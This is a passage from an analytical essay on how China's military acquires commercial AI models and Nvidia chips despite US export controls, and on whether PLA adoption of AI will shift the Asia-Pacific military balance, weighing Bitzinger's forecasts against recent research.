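Language models are the clearest case of the PLA getting civilian AI without recruiting the company that made it. In *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, McFaul and Bresnick describe PLA requests for systems built on models from commercial labs such as DeepSeek and Alibaba. In August 2025 one unit requested a DeepSeek model for translating, writing documents, analyzing flight paths and comparing images. Another request was for a DeepSeek-based system to command a group of unmanned vehicles. Anyone can download DeepSeek's models, so a contractor with the right certificates can build on one without DeepSeek needing a license, a secrecy committee or a contract with the PLA. This avoids most of the barriers that Evron and Yang describe in their essays. It also depends little on MCF, since a foreign army could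 download the same model.

### Can the United States stop it?

Bitzinger wrote in 2021 that the United States might be unable to halt China's exploitation of dual-use technology because many of the technologies are already too widespread to restrict. His footnote cites his own 2004 article, so the argument long predates the current controls on AI chips. Advanced chips are much less widespread. The most sought-after ones come from a few American designers, chiefly Nvidia, so if controls can work on any dual-use technology, they should work on these chips. Washington barred sales of Nvidia's A100 chip to China in October 2022, and a year later it extended the ban to the A800, which Nvidia had made to comply with the first rules.

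The PLA kept seeking both chips. *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls* (Costello, 2026) analyzes more than 3,800 Chinese military and government procurement records. The records run from 2019 through 2025, and more than 540 name a particular chip, according to the publisher's announcement, WireScreen's *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The A100 appears in 177 and the newer H100 in 58. Some of these records may predate the ban, and some tenders failed, so the totals do not measure evasion of the ban. WireScreen sells data on Chinese companies, so it has a commercial interest in the subject.

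The National University of Defense Technology, which has been on a US trade blacklist since 2015, awarded a contract worth about $55 million for a computing cluster to Digital China, a distributor listed on the Shenzhen stock exchange. Some of the 374 suppliers had only one employee, and some had switched from trading food to distributing chips. Military buyers often asked for Nvidia chips inside servers from approved Chinese brands, so that the purchase would look domestic. The PLA's logistics force bought time on a commercial company's machines for about $2.8 million, which leaves no shipment for customs officers to stop. WireScreen also found failed tenders and shortages. Costello concludes that the controls raised costs at every stage without cutting the PLA off.

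University purchases show why it is so hard to separate civilian from military use. *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026), from C4ADS, an American nonprofit that investigates security threats, lists restricted American hardware that Chinese universities and research institutions sought or bought between July 2025 and January 2026. One contract supplied Nvidia networking equipment to Peking University's health science center for medical AI. C4ADS notes that the university has indirect ties to the defense industry. The equipment may only ever be used for medical work, but an export official could not easily check. Bitzinger was describing this difficulty when he wrote that dual-use sales look like ordinary commerce. The problem extends to Nvidia's partners in China, which had supplied organizations linked to the military, according to a report by The Wire China summarized in CSET's *Nvidia's China Partners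 and the PLA* (2026).

American policy has not been consistent either. In December 2025 the Trump administration made it possible for Nvidia to sell its H200 chip to China under license, but in April 2026 Congress was considering bills that would tighten the rules. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has argued that the PLA "simply can't rely" on American chips for security reasons. McFaul and Bresnick answer that the PLA published hundreds of requests for American AI hardware between 2023 and 2026. They cannot say how much of that hardware the PLA uses, however, and many other requests require Chinese technology.

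So far the evidence supports Bitzinger's limited claim that the United States might not be able to halt the transfers. Whether it can slow them probably depends on quantity. In May 2025 a PLA laboratory asked for sixteen H100s to support modeling work with DeepSeek and Alibaba models, and a determined buyer can probably find that many whatever the rules are. Training a leading model takes many thousands of chips, which are much harder to buy through shell companies. Controls therefore have a better chance of slowing the PLA indirectly, by holding back the commercial labs whose models it borrows.

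## Whether Chinese military AI shifts the balance in the Asia-Pacific

Chips and AI models matter to China's neighbors only if the PLA can turn them into an advantage in combat. Bitzinger has published forecasts on this subject since 2016, first about information networks and later about AI. He consistently expects military change to come slowly, but also warns that China is becoming more dangerous to its region.

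### Bitzinger's forecasts, 2016 to 2023

In February 2016 Bitzinger wrote a commentary for RSIS, *China's "Informationised Warfare"*, on the PLA's reforms, which included creating joint commands and a Rocket Force. Under its 2015 strategy paper, the PLA was also to stop valuing land above sea. Bitzinger thought it "premature" to say that China would soon catch up with the most advanced military technology. The PLA still consisted mainly of ships, aircraft and tanks, to which it was gradually adding networks. He nevertheless thought the greatest threat to the region's security was the combination of a better-armed PLA and a nationalist government more willing to use force, and he recommended a little more containment.

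Bitzinger was more enthusiastic about the technology in a June 2019 article with Raska, which called AI potentially "game changing". But they expected sustained funding, expertise and adaptable institutions to matter more than the inventions. They also thought China still trailed Western arms makers in propulsion, unmanned platforms and defense electronics.

Bitzinger set out most of his argument about AI in a February 2021 commentary, *4IR* (2021), and expanded it in his 2022 article. It has five steps:

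1. Better technology makes better weapons, which bring military power and then political power.
2. The information-technology RMA of the 1990s and 2000s promised superiority through information dominance, networked forces and long-range precision strikes. It "overpromised", and armed forces changed how they fight only cautiously and gradually.
3. AI may bring a real RMA. It can interpret far more sensor data than people can, and it can run weapons that need little human control, such as swarms of drones supervised by one soldier.
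4. The effects on military balances will probably take decades, because armed forces are slow to absorb new technology.
5. Full use of AI may remain a "big boys' club" of a few large, advanced countries. Smaller states can still add drones, simple AI and cyber tools fairly cheaply.

Bitzinger became more confident over time that AI brings power. In 2019 he and Raska wrote that it does so "in theory". In his January 2021 essay he added that technology often does so in practice, and in his 2022 article he dropped the qualification. The 2019 version is the easiest to defend. Takagi (2025) points out in *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?* that France had more and better tanks than Germany in 1940, but used them to support infantry and lost. Bitzinger accepts the general point, since he says a revolution in military affairs also needs new concepts and new organization.

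In their introduction to *The AI Wave in Defence Innovation* (2023), Raska and Bitzinger ask how modern armies are integrating AI, what its strategic impact is and which variables influence its adoption. The last question matters most for Bitzinger's forecast, because he expects armies to adopt AI much more slowly than laboratories develop it.

### Can a paradigm shift take decades?

Bitzinger ends the 2022 article by predicting "a real paradigm shift" in warfare, shortly after saying that the effects will likely take decades. Both can be true if the shift is large but slow. But in February 2021 he described a revolution in military affairs (RMA) as discontinuous and disruptive, and faulted the previous one for being gradual. By that standard, AI will not bring about an RMA if it changes war in small steps over thirty years.

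Bitzinger could avoid the problem by arguing that a long preparation may end in an abrupt change. Takagi notes that Germany worked out its theory of armored warfare in the 1920s, when tanks were still primitive, and the results became obvious only when France fell. A similar pattern in military AI would make "decades" less reassuring, because the military balance could look stable until the first campaign. Bitzinger does not say whether he expects the change to be steady or abrupt.

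Bitzinger says only that "mind-boggling breakthroughs" will take decades to have an impact, which does not rule out lesser uses of AI mattering sooner. He also writes, confusingly, that the challenges of military adoption "will likely be much less or take longer than anticipated", though the context makes it fairly clear that he means adoption will be slow.

Nobody can confirm Bitzinger's forecast yet, since even two decades from 2022 would end in 2042. For now the evidence can only show whether the PLA is moving faster than he expected. AI has advanced very quickly since he wrote, but that does not refute him, because his reasons for delay concern military adoption rather than AI research. The advances would count against him if they also made adoption easier, which is plausible. A model that can read documents and write software needs less custom engineering than the systems of 2022 did,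 although it still needs secure networks, military data and officers who know when to trust it.

### Keeping American forces out without AI

In a January 2021 roundtable essay, Bitzinger warned that successful military-civil fusion could pose a "worrying challenge" to the United States and its allies. This is consistent with a slow AI revolution because the warning depends on fusion succeeding, and the "world-class" military he had in mind is a goal for 2049. Also, most of China's anti-access/area-denial capability, such as its missiles and submarines, does not depend on advanced AI. He wrote that China's precision weapons and its command and surveillance networks had already been eroding American superiority for years. The PLA was building strong defenses within the first island chain, which runs from Japan through Taiwan to the Philippines, and he expected it to extend them farther into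 the Pacific.

Later evidence supports him on this. Frohman and Rausch (2025), in *The PLA's Long March toward a World-Class Military*, write that China has the world's largest arsenal of ground-based conventional missiles. They also rate its large warships, air-defense missiles and amphibious assault forces as world-class. Shugart (2026), in *The Risks of Downplaying China's Military*, adds that China has hardened dozens of air bases and modified civilian ferries to launch amphibious armored vehicles. Modifying the ferries is a very simple form of civil-military integration.

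These developments make Bitzinger's 2016 caution look too strong for missiles and warships, where China became one of the world's leaders in less than a decade. His caution holds up better for jet engines and quiet submarines, which Frohman and Rausch still list as shortfalls. The PLA gained most of this strength by adding and replacing equipment year after year, much as Bitzinger had described. Gradual change was therefore enough to alter the regional balance, and AI might alter it further without revolutionizing warfare.

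AI would probably help A2/AD most by finding moving targets. A missile is of little use against an aircraft carrier unless someone can locate the ship, track it and pass its position to the launcher in time. Jones and colleagues think the PLA could struggle in wartime with "dynamic targeting", or quickly finding and hitting targets it did not plan for and then assessing the damage. If software solved even part of this problem, the missiles China already owns would become more dangerous. This is a more immediate concern than fully autonomous armies, and it could happen well before the end of the decades-long period Bitzinger describes.

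Jones and colleagues consider the PLA a particularly serious threat within the first island chain and increasingly within the second, farther out in the Pacific. But its limited airlift, sealift and overseas bases would make it hard to sustain operations that far away. Detecting and fighting submarines also remains a major weakness.

### How far the PLA has got with AI

In a chapter for the Frohman and Rausch volume, Nouwens tried to establish how Chinese researchers see the PLA's progress. The chapter combines earlier research with articles from *PLA Daily*, the military's official newspaper, and papers from Chinese institutions. It focuses on command systems and simulation because the PLA worries about its commanders' decisions and lack of combat experience.

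Nouwens found that the PLA had so far used AI mostly in weapons and support functions. It probably uses basic AI for some intelligence work, and it has started or will soon start using AI to predict when equipment needs maintenance. Simulation is more advanced, and commanders already train with it. The most ambitious project is a "command brain" that would combine data from many sensors, recommend actions and eventually make some decisions itself. Chinese writers would let it handle tactical tasks such as air defense, where people react too slowly, but would leave decisions about starting wars or using nuclear weapons to humans. Nouwens calls this technology "nascent" and concludes that the PLA will not be able to put it into operation in the near term. Almost all the Chinese writers complained that the PLA lacks accurate military data for training algorithms.

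This is good support for Bitzinger's view of the near term. Nouwens also cites a 2023 study by Jacob Stokes, Alexander Sullivan and Noah Greene that expected narrow, incremental changes at first and revolutionary ones only in the medium to long term. However, Nouwens concludes that nobody can accurately measure AI integration, so nobody, including Bitzinger, can be sure the PLA is slow. Authors in *PLA Daily* may be giving personal views, and China has restricted foreigners' access to academic databases, so outsiders could be missing the most advanced work.

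Takagi, a colonel on Japan's Joint Staff, asked whether the PLA believes its own publicity. He read all of the roughly 370 military theory articles that *PLA Daily* published in 2023 and found that 132 discussed the military use of AI, including 40 on decision-making and 27 on unmanned weapons. The writers were well aware of the dangers, including biased or faked data, weapons that escape control and wars that escalate faster than politicians can react. CSET's 2024 review of 59 Chinese journal articles had already found similar worries. RAND researchers reviewed more than 100 articles for a study published in 2026 and found that many PLA decision-makers were starting to recognize major obstacles to AI integration.

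Takagi argues that the PLA is pressing ahead anyway because its theorists expect AI to create new forms of war in which many of the old problems no longer matter. They want China to design those wars and make its enemies respond. Takagi warns that such bets often fail. In the 1920s some theorists thought bombers alone could win wars, but in the Second World War no country surrendered because of strategic bombing alone. The PLA's theorists share Bitzinger's belief in a paradigm shift but are less patient about it. Their articles are evidence of their intentions but provide little evidence of what Chinese units can do.

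### Who would command

For *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, Lim (2026) ran keyword searches on more than 145,000 *PLA Daily* articles from January 2018 to June 2026. The number of articles asserting that a human commander has the final say over AI rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. Coverage of AI in general grew more slowly, from 967 articles to 2,513. Lim notes that the counts measure what the PLA officially repeats, not what its officers privately believe.

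Meanwhile, Xi has been removing the commanders this promise depends on. In January 2026 the defense ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli, the last two top leaders with substantial operational experience. That left only Xi and a career discipline inspector on the Central Military Commission, which runs the PLA. Lim thinks the purges and the interest in AI both come from Xi's distrust of his officers, and that Xi hopes machines will make up for them. Nouwens similarly suggests that corruption in the high command could lead the Party to seek AI-enabled command as protection against disloyalty.

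If they are right, the PLA might adopt AI quickly for political reasons without fighting any better. Jones and colleagues, who set out to examine weaknesses, describe several that software is unlikely to fix. Commanders share authority with political commissars, which could cause confusion and delay in combat. The services are still learning to fight together. Corruption may have led to defective weapons, false training certificates and invented maintenance records, and an AI system trained on false records would repeat the errors. China also has little recent combat experience. Ma (2026), in *China's military suffers from 'peace disease' despite massive spending on weapons*, reports the same study's judgment that the PLA performed relatively poorly in its last major war, against Vietnam.

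These findings favor Bitzinger and Raska's 2019 emphasis on institutions over inventions, but they do not show that China would lose. Jones and colleagues stress that China has improved in almost every area and that every military, including the US military, would face serious problems in a major war.

### The case for faster change

In *China's AI Arsenal* (*Foreign Affairs*, 2026), CSET researchers Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul present the main case against a slow timetable. They draw on thousands of PLA procurement requests from the previous three years and conclude that the PLA "is delivering" on its ambitions. They describe drone swarms that can identify, track and jointly attack a target, and systems for steering unmanned vehicles, detecting cyberattacks and targeting satellites. PLA personnel already use AI to simulate battlefields. At a parade in September 2025, China displayed aerial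 and underwater drones, unmanned ground vehicles, and autonomous jets meant to fly alongside piloted aircraft. Only six years earlier, Raska and Bitzinger had listed unmanned platforms as a Chinese weakness, a judgment that now looks badly out of date.

Bresnick and his co-authors think China is betting that small improvements from its quick, cheap prototypes will accumulate, rather than waiting for breakthroughs. If they are right, AI could affect the military balance without any single decisive weapon, so slow breakthroughs are weaker evidence that its effects will also be slow.

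However, most of the evidence concerns systems that the PLA is developing, prototyping or requesting. A parade shows that a vehicle exists and perhaps that it can move, but not that it works under jamming or that soldiers can use it. Bresnick and his co-authors acknowledge this limitation, pointing to Ukraine, where training operators and avoiding attacks on friendly drones matter as much as the drones' technical capabilities. They also say that the PLA lacks much of the data it needs, such as classified images of military equipment and the signatures of enemy radars. They think the United States still leads in computing power, talent and operational experience, but expect China's experiments to keep the gap narrow.

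In CSET's *The Obstacles to China's AI Power* (2024), published fourteen months earlier, Bresnick had put more weight on the difficulties. The change of emphasis is reasonable, since procurement requests are better evidence of activity than journal articles, but the obstacles remain. Given the newer evidence, Bitzinger's estimate of "decades" looks too long for useful AI tools, especially in surveillance, targeting and drones, but the evidence does not yet contradict his estimate for a wholesale change in how the PLA fights.

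### Smaller states and the 2030 forecast

China's neighbors can use new technology too. Bitzinger wrote in February 2021 that armed drones, underwater vehicles and swarms could give smaller forces advantages against stronger ones, and in 2022 he cited Ukraine's use of fairly cheap Turkish drones against Russian tanks. He does not work out what this would mean for a war with China. An invasion fleet has to cross open water and land within reach of the defenders, so cheap drones could help Taiwan threaten Chinese ships, much as China's missiles are meant to threaten American ones. Jones and colleagues similarly recommend that the United States and its allies exploit the PLA's undersea weakness by building large numbers of inexpensive underwater drones.

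The PLA is also learning from the drone fighting in Ukraine. In *Learning Without Bleeding*, Lee and Bondar (2026) trace how it is using those lessons to change its training, procurement, hardware and force structure. Any advantage smaller states gain from drones may therefore be temporary, particularly since China has a very large civilian drone industry.

Bitzinger's only dated forecast appears in the January 2021 essay, where he wrote that advanced learning systems, autonomous weapons and quantum technology were all unlikely to spread widely across East Asia before 2030. He blurred the claim by adding that some small states could successfully add "autonomous systems and AI" to their existing forces. In 2022 he changed the quoted phrase to "simple robots, AI, and offensive cyber systems" and dropped the date, saying only that highly autonomous armed drones were unlikely to spread widely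 in the foreseeable future.

The part about learning systems already looks wrong, at least on access, because any government in the region can download a capable Chinese language model. Turning one into a dependable military system is harder. The part about autonomous weapons is still open. Nouwens cites a February 2024 judgment by Stokes that even China had not yet developed fully autonomous lethal systems, and the jets in the 2025 parade do not prove that it has them in service. Whether such weapons spread widely by 2030 also depends on what Taiwan, Japan, South Korea and Singapore field. Their drone purchases alone will not settle the question, since many drones still need a person to choose the target.
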